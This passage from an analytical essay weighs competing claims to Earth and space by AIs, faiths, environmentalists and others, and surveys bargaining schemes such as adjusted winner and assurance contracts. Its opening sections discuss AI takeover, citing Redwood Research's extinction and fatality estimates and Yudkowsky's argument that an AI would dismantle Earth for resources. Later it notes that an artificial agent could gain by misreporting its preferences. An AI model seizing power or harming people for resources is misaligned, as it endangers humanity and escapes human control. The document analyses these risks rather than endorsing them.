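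πR² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one part in 2.2 billion.

Lost time could matter more to an agent in a hurry to expand. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month. By Ord's figures, each year of delay loses about one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies.

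| What an expanding agent gives up by sparing Earth | Share |
|---|---|
| Earth's matter | 3 × 10⁻²⁸ of the matter in reachable stars |
| The sunlight that falls on Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output |
| One month of expansion | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of the reachable galaxies |

In the long run, delaying expansion into space by a month loses more than 10¹⁶ times as many resources as giving up Earth's matter. An agent that values resources linearly therefore has much more reason to want Earth as an early base than as raw material. It would need the base only temporarily, but heavy industry could boil the oceans in that time.

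### Why a small cost may not save Earth

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligent AI could easily spare Earth but would also have to want to. He therefore disagrees with people who conclude from figures like these that such AIs would leave Earth alone. An AI that surrounded the Sun with energy collectors would have to give up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the energy it could collect to leave a hole for Earth's light. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who would like it, although he could afford to give that amount to any one of them.

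Yudkowsky also doubts that humanity could buy the sunlight. The law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. But the law assumes that both countries continue to exist. When cars replaced horses, some horses were no longer worth their feed. Similarly, an AI would sell Earth its sunlight only if people could use it to make something the AI valued more than whatever the AI could make with it.

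An AI with bounded values might stop expanding before it needed Earth's light. Yudkowsky expects companies to keep building more ambitious AIs because those are more profitable, and adds that an easygoing AI might build a more ambitious successor. He limits his conclusion to AIs that do not care about humans. An AI that did care could power every human body with a total of 800 gigawatts, about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so the size of the Solar System would hardly matter.

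Most replies therefore concern whether an AI would care at all. Commenters on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* point out that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, more than a million times the sum in the example. One notes that humanity would be asking to keep something it already has, which may be easier to grant than a gift. Another suggests that an AI might spare its creators to show other powerful AIs that it is trustworthy. A more pessimistic commenter argues that caring a little would not be enough, because air and food would become expensive if AIs were dismantling Earth, and an AI willing to pay only one dollar for a person's survival would let that person die.

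Redwood Research guesses that there is an 85% chance that AIs that seized power would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 70% chance that this motive would exist and be enough to protect people from industrial expansion. It might not be enough if the AIs were impatient, raced each other, or neglected such a low priority. Since a takeover could also kill people directly, Redwood's overall guess is that if AIs took over, there would be a 25% chance of human extinction, and about half of the people now alive would be expected to die. AIs that spared humanity might still destroy the biosphere and keep people in shelters.

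The argument that an AI would give up little by sparing Earth also depends on how the AI's concern for people grows with its resources. A commenter on the Redwood notes imagines an AI that counts each person it kills as −1 and each star it uses as +1,000. For this AI, killing eight billion people would be as bad as losing eight million stars, and the commenter thinks it would slow its expansion to avoid that. But if the reachable galaxies contain 10²² stars, and a year's delay loses about two trillion of them, the AI would accept a delay of only about two minutes. An AI that set aside a billionth of its resources for Earth could accept a delay of about five years. An AI that cares a little about people might therefore spare Earth or not, depending on whether it has a fixed concern for each person or sets aside a fixed share of its resources.

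### Who else might claim Earth

The other possible claimants want Earth for what has happened there or for what lives there. Religious believers want access to particular places and sometimes control of them. Defenders of wild nature want ecosystems to continue without management, while people concerned about wild-animal suffering want to change or end those ecosystems. Digital descendants, minds copied from human brains or derived from such copies, might consider Earth their birthplace as much as anyone else's.

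*Sanctuary for Humans*, an online essay, proposes reserving Earth or the Solar System for biological humans forever. People now alive have a strong motive to reject any future without biological humans, even if it would be better. The essay argues that they could think more clearly about the rest of the universe if they knew they would be safe. It estimates that virtual humans might need so few resources that a future full of them could be thousands or millions of times better. Reserving one star system would hardly reduce that gain.

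People would have to believe the promise, since anyone who doubted it would still be bargaining for their life. It is also unclear how long the reserve would last. If the promise covered only people now alive, it might lapse when the last of them died, while a promise to humans in general would give later generations a claim too. A commenter on *on eating the sun*, a post about using the Sun's matter, expects that under any roughly democratic system many people, probably the vast majority, would want to live on Earth in their physical bodies. The commenter also expects that many would want children.

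### Which claims conflict

Many of these claims are compatible. Believers could worship inside a human reserve, for example, and digital descendants might want only to visit. The main conflicts are between the following groups.

| Claimants | What they would fight over | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Two faiths that revere the same shrine | Who controls it and who may pray there | Little outside the shrine itself |
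| Biological humans who want a reserve, and digital descendants | Whether the descendants may enter their own birthplace | Visits, or computers in orbit |
| Defenders of wild nature, and people who want to end wild-animal suffering | Every habitat where animals suffer | A promise to keep wild animals off other planets |
| Biological humans who want a reserve, and defenders of wild nature | Land for farms and cities | Separate zones, like today's national parks |
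| Agents who want a base, and everyone who wants Earth intact | Early industry that could ruin the air and oceans | A short delay, or a base on the Moon or an asteroid |

*Stratified Utopia* proposes leaving the region near Earth to people with modest wants. In a discussion under the essay, its author gave the Temple Mount as an exception. Some people would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Jewish Temple there, and others would mourn if somebody destroyed the Al-Aqsa Mosque to make way for it. Both groups want the same hilltop, so neither has a reason to accept a distant galaxy instead.

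The author also described a value that scores −1 if any suffering exists on Earth and 0 if none does. Someone with this value gains nothing if 99.9% of the suffering on Earth ends, or if the rest of the galaxy has none. People who care about total suffering could let Earth stay wild in return for a promise about other planets. If settlers would otherwise take wild animals to a billion planets much like Earth, keeping the animals off two of those planets would prevent more suffering than emptying Earth of wildlife.

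A reader questioned the author's view that such values are rare and called this the main issue. The reader expected that in any future, either Tomasik or people who value nature for its own sake would lose. Another reader suggested that everyone might stay on Earth and also have millions of copies in space. People could then agree to live as traditional humans on Earth, since this would restrict only a tiny fraction of their copies. This could satisfy both those who want a reserve and those who want a digital life, if they accepted copies of themselves as a continuation of their own lives.

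### Testing whether Earth is indivisible

Hassner considers a place indivisible if dividing it would spoil it, the parties mean the same place, and nothing can replace it. Earth clearly meets the last condition for anyone who cares about its history, but only partly meets the other two.

People already divide Earth into countries, and a human reserve could cover just one continent. The air and oceans are harder to divide. A treaty that gave people Europe would be worthless to them if an AI's factories boiled the Pacific.

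The boundaries are also uncertain. *Sanctuary for Humans* leaves open whether the reserve is a planet or a whole star system. People who want to live under natural sunlight need the Sun to keep shining. If they also want an unchanged night sky, their claim covers every star they can see. Vague boundaries let negotiators shrink a claim, as Sosis argues about sacred lands, but they also let it grow, as the Hindu claim did at Ayodhya.

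Hassner's two measures of importance, centrality and vulnerability, could both change. Earth is central to almost everyone now, partly because nobody has a home anywhere else, but after a million years in space, most people's ancestors might have lived elsewhere for thousands of generations. Being a place of origin does not by itself make a site contested. Archaeologists have found early human fossils and some of the oldest known stone tools at Olduvai Gorge in Tanzania, yet no religion or nation has gone to war to control it as the birthplace of humanity.

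Vulnerability is how strictly a group controls behavior at a site. It is high at some of Earth's shrines but low for the planet as a whole, where people eat, trade and dump rubbish without anyone calling it desecration. In Sosis's terms, Earth is more like a sacred land than a shrine, which should make it easier to share. A reserve for "humans and humans only" could change that, because it would have a guarded border and the mere presence of a digital mind could count as a violation.

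### Copies, simulations and relics

If some claimants would accept a copy of Earth, the others could keep the original. People who value Earth for its beaches, cities and company might be satisfied with a simulation. A commenter on *Sanctuary for Humans* suspects that a simulation would take few resources, since a virtual beach only has to look right to the person standing on it. Redwood Research guesses that keeping people alive as uploads, or digital copies of their minds, might take a trillionth of an AI's resources or less. But it counts uploading people as killing them if they would object even after reflection, so uploading does not solve the problem for them, however few resources it takes.

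A copy cannot have the original's history, so believers do not treat a replica of a shrine as the shrine itself. Defenders of wild nature might also reject a perfect replica of a forest because it did not evolve. Other claimants might value a copy at some fraction of the original's worth, and even a partial substitute could prevent a war.

Suppose that two parties toss a coin for Earth and the loser receives a copy. The original is worth 1 to each party and the copy is worth c. As in the earlier examples, a fight has even odds and takes 0.2 from each side. If fighting means forfeiting the copy, a fight is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 to the loser, who does better to accept the result when c is above 0.3. If the loser can keep the copy and fight anyway, a fight is worth 0.5 + 0.5c − 0.2, so accepting is better only when c is above 0.6. Offering a copy does not make believers who think it worthless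 any more willing to accept the result.

Relocating a relic preserves the object but separates it from its place. The Apollo 12 astronauts brought parts of Surveyor 3, an earlier robotic lander, back from the Moon. Nobody could do the same with Neil Armstrong's footprints, because their interest lies in where he left them. Readers of Centauri Dreams, a website about space exploration, disagreed about how to treat such relics. One wanted museums to take the hardware from other worlds but leave the Apollo 11 site as it is. Another saw nothing wrong with walking over the old tracks and thought good records would be more useful to historians.

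A few claimants might therefore accept a relic or a simulation now. More might do so later, since believers have sometimes moved their devotion from one city to another over generations. Negotiators could offer copies to anyone who wanted them, but they could not assume that people who refused were being unreasonable, because those people may value a connection with the past that no copy has.

### Wilderness and heritage rules in space

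Some people already want to put parts of the Solar System off limits. In *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, Elvis and Milligan (2019) propose that humanity use at most one-eighth of the Solar System's exploitable material while economic growth remains exponential. They chose an eighth because use would then need to double only three more times to consume everything. If use grew by 3.5% a year, it would double every 20 years, reach the limit after about 400 years, and exhaust the material 60 years later.

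The limit is less strict than it sounds, because an eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is more than a million times Earth's known reserves. People could also use more than an eighth of one object if they used less of another. Elvis and Milligan accept that unique places may need stronger protection, but they doubt that calling a place absolutely non-negotiable will persuade later generations.

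Elvis and Milligan's scheme, a proposal with no legal force, suits asteroids better than Earth because most asteroids are interchangeable. It takes no position on how much of Earth people should use. They want people to adopt it early, before anyone has interests that it would threaten. The same reasoning would favor settling Earth's status before anyone has a use for its matter.

In *Interplanetary Environmentalism (Part 2)*, Oman-Reagan suggests heritage zones across the Solar System and argues that landscapes on other worlds may have a right to remain as they are. He also points out that parks on Mars would not survive an attempt to make the whole planet more like Earth. As with Earth's air and oceans, a boundary around part of a planet does not protect it from changes to the rest.

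The places where people first walked on the Moon have slightly more protection. The U.S. *One Small Step to Protect Human Heritage in Space Act* (2020) requires NASA to make following its Apollo site guidelines a condition of its lunar contracts and partnerships. NASA can waive the condition for valuable work if it gives Congress 30 days' notice. NASA need only inform other federal agencies of the guidelines and encourage them to follow similar practices. The act, which Congress has not amended, does not bind foreign governments, or companies that go to the Moon without NASA.

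International law adds little protection for the Moon landing sites. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the United States still owns the landers it left behind, but every country has free access to all areas of the Moon, including the ground where astronauts left footprints. Centauri Dreams noted in December 2024 that UNESCO's World Heritage Convention does not apply beyond Earth. The Artemis Accords, a set of agreements about lunar exploration, mention historic sites but are not binding.

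The risk to the sites is growing because more spacecraft are reaching the Moon, and crashing a spacecraft there is a convenient way to dispose of it. A SpaceX rocket stage hit the Moon in August 2026. *Moon Heritage* (David 2026) reports that an international committee on aerospace heritage has since met in Italy to discuss protecting the sites, aiming to develop guidelines for such crashes. The committee can recommend guidelines but cannot enforce them.

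### The Navajo objection to human remains on the Moon

The Navajo Nation's dispute with NASA is a rare case of a community making a sacred claim to a whole celestial body. In 1999, NASA deliberately crashed a probe on the Moon that carried some of the ashes of the planetary scientist Eugene Shoemaker. The Navajo, who regard the Moon as sacred, objected. NASA apologized and promised to consult them before authorizing anything similar.

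In December 2023, the Navajo president, Buu Nygren, learned that a private lander would soon carry ashes to the Moon for customers of the burial companies Celestis and Elysium Space. He asked the government to delay the launch and called the plan a "profound desecration" in the Navajo Nation's *Statement on human remains to be sent to moon*. *Biden Administration to Consult with Navajo About Human Remains on the Moon* reports that NASA replied that it had bought space on the lander but had no say over the other cargo. The head of Celestis said that "nobody owns the Moon" and that its service was a celebration, not a desecration. The lander's maker said the ashes would stay on board and never touch the surface. The launch went ahead on 8 January 2024, but the lander failed before reaching the Moon.

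The Navajo claim covers the whole Moon, but it would be easy to satisfy. Nygren said that his people do not oppose exploration, only burials that affect Native cultures, and that people, animals and plants come from the Earth and should return to it. A rule against such burials could therefore satisfy the claim while leaving almost every use of the Moon open to others and without giving the Navajo any territory.

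The Navajo objection to burials on the Moon has a weak legal basis. The Space Review's *The intersection of cultural beliefs and mythos with non-governmental space activities* argues that tribal sovereignty does not extend to space and that the Navajo misread a federal guide to sacred sites, which protects places on Earth with views of the sky, not the Moon itself. The essay also warns that China could use similar cultural claims to obstruct American missions. As with the settlers' adopted values, a concession to a sincere group may encourage others to make the same claim for advantage. But the essay supports this warning only with a hypothetical case, and the Navajo had been objecting since the late 1990s, long before the private landings it discusses.

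According to the Navajo Nation's *Navajo President Buu Nygren, Navajo Council Speaker Crystalyne Curley urge protection*, the two leaders met the head of NASA in February 2024 and asked that tribes be included in decisions about space. NASA said it was willing to review its policies but could not make a firm commitment before a legal review.

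## Settlements that do not divide the thing in dispute

In larger disputes, as with the Navajo objection to burials on the Moon, the parties can bargain over something other than ownership. They can agree on how people may use the space, find a use that both sides like, jointly pay for something that everyone values a little, or concede some issues in exchange for others. Unlike a lottery or a rotation, these deals don't require the parties to gamble on owning the whole or take turns owning it.

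### Rules of conduct in exchange for space

Tomasik's compromise between deep ecologists and animal welfarists consists of rules about which animals to keep. The welfarists eliminate about 60% of the wild animals that suffer, starting with insects that larger animals don't depend on. They keep some of every species, and add robot animals and simulations that leave out the suffering. Each side values this compromise at 60, compared with the 50 it expects from a struggle.

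Tomasik made up the scores to illustrate the argument, and they depend on the ecologists accepting substitutes. He notes that the philosopher Daniel Dennett was glad to know there were predators in his woods even if he never saw them, and would have been less satisfied with "robot beasties".

Tomasik also draws the possible deals as a curve on which the ecologists get 100 − A²/100 points when the welfarists get A. The welfarists' first 20 points take only 4 from the ecologists, because the first changes are the ones the ecologists mind least, while their last 20 points take 36. Even a weak side can therefore do fairly well. If the welfarists had only a 20% chance of winning, the Nash solution would give them about a third of what they wanted and the ecologists nearly nine-tenths.

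In space, one side could accept limits on its conduct in return for more territory. Tomasik suggests that people who want to reduce suffering could give up stars and planets they might otherwise have controlled. In return, others would run their computations without causing suffering, even if this took slightly more resources. In the earlier example, a rival can remove 90% of the suffering in its galaxies by giving up 5% of their value.

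| Deal | Rival's score | Suffering reducers' score |
|---|---|---|
| Even split with no rules | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rival gets 99% of the galaxies and follows the rules | 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 0.94 | 1 − 0.99 × 0.1 ≈ 0.90 |

The suffering reducers can give up so much because they don't want to fill the galaxies with anything. They mainly need some computing power to work out how to prevent suffering.

This kind of deal suits people who want less of something bad, but not people who want none of it anywhere, since a tenth of the suffering remains. It doesn't work for the preservers either, because only a ban on settlement would satisfy them, and settlers who accepted a ban would have no use for extra territory. People attached to a particular place can benefit if they care about what happens there, as the Navajo do, but not if they need to control it.

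Rules of conduct are harder to enforce than borders, because a distant observer may see who occupies a galaxy but not how they treat the minds inside it. Tomasik suggests mixing the factions in every galaxy so that each can keep the others in check. Alternatively, the parties could agree on a single design for all the probes they send out, so that nobody would gain by claiming extra space. Compensating a rival for not causing suffering may also encourage others to threaten to cause it.

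Whether such a deal looks like a taboo tradeoff depends on what each side gives up. Suffering reducers who surrender stars give up an ordinary good to protect a sacred one. Participants in the hospital experiment hardly objected when the director quickly gave up $1,000,000 to save Johnny. A treaty that permitted the remaining suffering might draw much stronger objections. In another of Tomasik's examples, a company trains robots with an effective but painful algorithm, and the legislature lets the company keep using it only where the company can show an ethics committee a clear need. The robots suffer much less than before, but the committee has to weigh their pain against the company's needs, which somebody who held their welfare sacred could find intolerable. These possible reactions are inferred from the hospital experiment, which did not test treaties or regulations.

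### One use that serves two value systems

Sometimes the parties can agree on a single use for all of the resources. A hybrid good is a use of resources that scores highly on two different value systems. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine one group that cares only about bliss and another that cares mainly about wisdom. The two groups could build one society whose members were both very blissful and very wise, instead of building two separate societies.

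Compared with an equal split, a hybrid can at most double the scores of two equal parties, but it could in principle multiply the scores of 100 parties by as much as 100. That would require a single use of resources that was nearly ideal for all 100 value systems. According to Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, such a use probably doesn't exist in most cases.

A hybrid can also change how much each party gets. Tomasik imagines an agent that wants only paperclips and another, half as powerful, that wants only staples. If they split the resources in proportion to their power, the paperclip agent gets two-thirds and the staple agent one-third. Tomasik then supposes that someone designs a staple with room for a paperclip inside. The staple agent wouldn't normally add the paperclips, but it can offer to do so in return for more resources.

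Suppose resources spent on these staples also produce half as many paperclips as the paperclip agent could have made with the same resources. The Nash solution then gives the staple agent half of the resources. Its score rises from 0.33 to 0.5, and the paperclip agent's rises from 0.67 to 0.75 (0.5 from its own resources and 0.25 from the staples). The weaker agent gains more because only its product is useful to both agents.

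Similar values do not necessarily make a hybrid easier to find. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Annie and Bob worship different gods. A temple that serves one god is useless to the other's follower, and taking turns would only divide the time. But Annie might be nearly as happy with a monastery in a protected forest as with one anywhere else, and the forest might also satisfy Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment.

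Annie and Bob conflict because they want different things from the same feature of the world. Annie and Claudia care about separate features, so one place can satisfy both. Caring about the same feature is less of a problem when each person finds the other's choice nearly as good as their own. For example, two people who want to create as much happiness as possible might disagree about the best kind of mind, but if each thinks the other's choice is 95% as good, they would have little to fight over. MacAskill thinks the best experiences may be far better than almost all others, in which case such mild disagreements could be uncommon.

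Hybrid goods can satisfy some people who would reject any division of territory. Someone who wants no suffering anywhere could accept a blissful and wise civilisation in every galaxy if it contained no suffering. No rival would then control a region where suffering might be allowed. The preservers could not accept it, because they want galaxies left untouched, and an inhabited galaxy is not. A party that only wants to do better than its rival gains nothing from a use that benefits both equally.

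A hybrid good avoids a taboo tradeoff in the narrow sense, because neither side has to sell anything sacred. But under Tetlock and colleagues' definition, sacred values also must not be mixed with ordinary ones. Annie might welcome a nature reserve around her monastery but be appalled by a casino inside it, even if the casino took up less room and didn't disturb anyone's prayers. Combining two sacred purposes can also cause offense, as a temple dedicated to both gods probably would.

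### Paying together for what everyone values a little

People with very different private aims may still share a weak preference for a moral public good, which is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whether or not they benefit personally. The economist Milton Friedman described the problem of paying for such goods in 1962, using the example of poverty. The sight of poverty distressed him, and he benefited equally whether he or somebody else paid to relieve it. Many people might therefore be willing to give only if everyone else did.

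The million galaxy owners in Forethought's example face the same problem. Suppose a galaxy of private projects is worth 1 to its owner and nothing to anyone else, while a galaxy of happy civilisations, the shared good, is worth 0.001 to every owner.

| What the owners do | Value to each owner |
|---|---|
| All pursue private projects | 1 |
| All create the shared good | 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 |
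| All but one create the shared good | 1,000.999 to the one who does not, 999.999 to each of the others |

With more than 1,000 owners, the switch benefits everyone; with fewer, it doesn't.

The last row shows the free-rider problem. Whatever the others do, each owner gains 0.999 by keeping a galaxy for private projects. If they all do this, each ends up with 1 instead of 1,000.

One possible solution is an assurance contract, which takes effect only if enough people sign it. A single refusal blocks the contract if everybody has to sign, but if 90% is enough, each person can hope that the others will reach the threshold without them. In Forethought's model, such a contract had only a 33% chance of taking effect among 1,000 people who valued the shared good 1% as much as their private projects. Among 100 million people who valued the shared good 0.001% as much, the chance was about 0.001%,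 even though each signatory would have paid $1 for a benefit worth $900.

Technology that lets people edit their own values could make free-riding easier. People who expect somebody to organize such a contract could make themselves stop caring about the shared good. The organizer would then have no reason to include them, and they could keep their resources while others provided what they used to want. The organizer could require a contribution from anybody who had ever cared, but would have to commit to this before people changed their values. The result would be another commitment race, between people trying to avoid contributing and organizers trying to stop them.

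Forethought therefore thinks the best approach at present is for governments to tax people and spend the money on the shared good. Taxes stop free-riding, but they also take resources from people who don't value what the government buys. A majority vote could force the preservers to pay for settling galaxies.

Some agents might cooperate without a government. An agent could treat its own choice as evidence of what many similar agents elsewhere in the universe, or in other universes, will choose. It can then expect them to fund the shared good if it does, and to try to free-ride if it tries to free-ride. This idea, called evidential cooperation in large worlds, works only for agents that accept this way of making decisions and believe their choices are correlated with those of enough others.

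The result also depends on what people want:

- **People who spend a fixed share of their resources on shared causes** do not spend more when cooperation makes each contribution go further. Forethought thinks many people behave this way now, since they rarely give much more after learning that some charities are far more effective than they had believed.
- **People with no shared values** have nothing to fund together, while people whose values are all the same would fund the shared good without a deal.
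- **People who care more about a smaller group** may prefer to cooperate within it. In one of Forethought's examples, a nationalist values benefits to the nation 100 times as much as the universal good. Joining a billion compatriots is then worth ten times as much to the nationalist as joining all ten billion people.
- **People with limited private wants** may fund less of the shared good when many of them share power. Suppose each person first wants one unit for private use, and values the shared good too little to give that up even if everyone cooperates. With 1,000 units, a single owner would spend 999 on the shared good, but 100 equal owners would spend only 900.

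Joint funding therefore suits a large group of people whose private wants are linear and who share a weaker moral aim. It offers little to people who want to own more than their rivals, but it could help the preservers if many other people cared slightly about untouched galaxies. Forethought mentions large nature preserves in space as an example of what people might fund together, though it thinks they have no value. But a contract that only 90% of owners had to sign would leave the rest free to settle their galaxies, so it would not satisfy anyone who wanted a complete ban.

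Paying for a sacred cause is not normally taboo, since believers give money to temples and environmentalists donate to protect forests. The conditions of the contract might cause more trouble, because a believer could be ashamed to promise to support a sacred cause only if enough other people did. The switch would also be a taboo tradeoff for anyone who had to abandon a sacred private project, such as a memorial to their ancestors, for a shared good they considered ordinary.

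### Points spread over many issues

When the parties disagree about several things, each can give way on the issues that matter less to it. The political scientist Steven Brams and the mathematician Alan Taylor devised a procedure for this called adjusted winner. Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues (2015), in *The Adjusted Winner Procedure*, set out how it works. Each side tells a mediator how much it values each issue, usually by dividing 100 points among them. The mediator then does the following:

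1. Award each issue to the side that gave it more points.
2. If one side has won more points than the other, look at the issues it won and divide its points for each by the other side's points. Transfer issues to the other side, starting with the lowest ratio, until both sides have the same total. This may require splitting the last issue.

Suppose the settlers are negotiating with moderate preservers who would accept some settlement.

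| Issue | Settlers' points | Preservers' points | First award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant galaxies | 50 | 30 | Settlers |
| Nearby galaxies | 30 | 20 | Settlers |
| Inspection of probes | 10 | 20 | Preservers |
| Protection of the Moon | 10 | 30 | Preservers |

The settlers begin with 80 points and the preservers with 50. The ratio is 50/30 ≈ 1.67 for the distant galaxies and 30/20 = 1.5 for the nearby ones, so the mediator starts by transferring nearby galaxies. If the settlers keep a fraction p of them, the totals are equal when

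50 + 30p = 50 + 20(1 − p)

which gives p = 0.4. The settlers keep all the distant galaxies and 40% of the nearby ones, while the preservers get the rest of the nearby galaxies and their way on the other two issues. Each side has 62 points, although splitting every issue evenly would have given them only 50 each.

If both sides report their values honestly, neither would prefer the other's share, and no other deal could help one side without hurting the other. Aziz and colleagues prove that no other procedure always produces an efficient deal that gives both sides equal totals and splits at most one issue.

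A side that knows the other's points can do better by lying. If the settlers reported 37, 23, 15 and 25 points in the order of the table, they would keep about 77% of the nearby galaxies. They would then have 73 points by their true values, and the preservers would have about 55. But if the settlers guessed wrongly and the preservers had put 40 points on the distant galaxies, the settlers would lose those galaxies in the first step. Pacific Standard reports that Brams sees this risk as a deterrent, because a side that hides what it cares about may end up with less of it. The risk would be less of a deterrent to an artificial agent that could predict its rival's points accurately.

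### When both sides want the same thing most

Suppose each side instead puts all 100 points on one galaxy. The mediator can award it to either side, but must then transfer half of it to the other to equalize the totals. Each side gets 50 points because the procedure assumes that half of an issue is worth half its points. But if the settlers want the whole galaxy inhabited and the preservers want it untouched, half may be worth nothing to the preservers. The other issues cannot compensate them, because the preservers gave those issues no points.

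Small differences in the points hardly help. If both sides put 97 points on the galaxy and 1 on each of three other issues, whoever gets the whole galaxy has at least 97 points and the other side at most 3. The parties are then left with a coin toss or a fight.

The procedure can cause problems even when the parties care about many issues. The winner of the first step starts by giving up the issue where the ratio of the two sides' points is lowest. If both sides put about 60 points on the same shrine, the ratio is close to 1, so the shrine is likely to be the first thing the winner must give up or share.

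How negotiators define the issues can determine whether they have to divide the thing in dispute. In *Fair Division, Adjusted Winner Procedure (AW), and the Israeli-Palestinian Conflict*, Massoud (2000) used a survey to estimate how many points each side would give each issue. When security and borders were separate issues, Israel won on East Jerusalem and the two sides had to compromise on borders. When they were combined, the two sides had to share East Jerusalem. Negotiators who foresaw this might argue as fiercely about the list of issues as about the city.

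The 1978 agreement between Egypt and Israel is a more favorable case. *Camp David* (Brams and Togman, 1996) found that the agreement was close to what the adjusted winner procedure would have given on the six issues in dispute. Brams and Togman think the procedure could have produced it faster and with less of a crisis. Since the two governments didn't use the procedure, the comparison depends on how the researchers reconstructed what each side wanted. The agreement is also a poor test of sacred disputes. Israel gave up the Sinai Peninsula, which, as *Camp David II* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2000) points out, was not sacred to its prime minister, Menachem Begin, unlike the West Bank, which was part of the historic Land of Israel.

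Adjusted winner therefore works best for parties that want different places or care about different issues. A group with bounded values may want only one galaxy and gain little from a second, but the procedure still adds up the points for both. Negotiators could avoid this by treating the first galaxy as a separate issue. The procedure cannot satisfy a party that wants to ban all settlement if the result leaves even one galaxy to the settlers.

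### Points as prices

Adjusted winner is the most likely of these methods to offend holders of sacred values, because its points resemble prices. A party that gives 90 points to a shrine and 10 to water rights has in effect valued the shrine at nine times the water rights. Even if the party gets the whole shrine, it has made a comparison that sacred values, as Tetlock and colleagues define them, rule out.

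Keeping the points confidential could reduce public outrage, but supporters might feel betrayed if they found out. Negotiators could also use separate lists for sacred and ordinary issues. Each side might then make a tragic tradeoff, giving up one sacred claim to secure another, without exchanging a shrine for water. But both sides would lose any gains from trading between the lists.

Selling the contested item would usually make the offence worse. Bredereck, Briman and colleagues (2026), in *Adjusted Winner*, propose selling some items instead of splitting them. In their example, the original procedure would require Alex and Belle to split a watch worth 56 to Alex and 50 to Belle. If they sell it for 50, Alex can keep art worth 44 and take 8 of the money, while Belle keeps a bag worth 10 and takes 42, so each has 52. The method also lets them mark an item as unsellable, which would protect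 a family heirloom or a shrine, but they may then have to accept unequal shares.

An artificial agent might not be offended by having to assign points, but it could still be unable to express its preferences with them. If it gave a galaxy lexical priority over ordinary goods, any finite number of points would understate how much the galaxy mattered to it. Putting all 100 points on the galaxy would leave none for the ordinary goods it also wanted, and Aziz and colleagues' version of the procedure rules this out by requiring each side to give every issue a value above zero.
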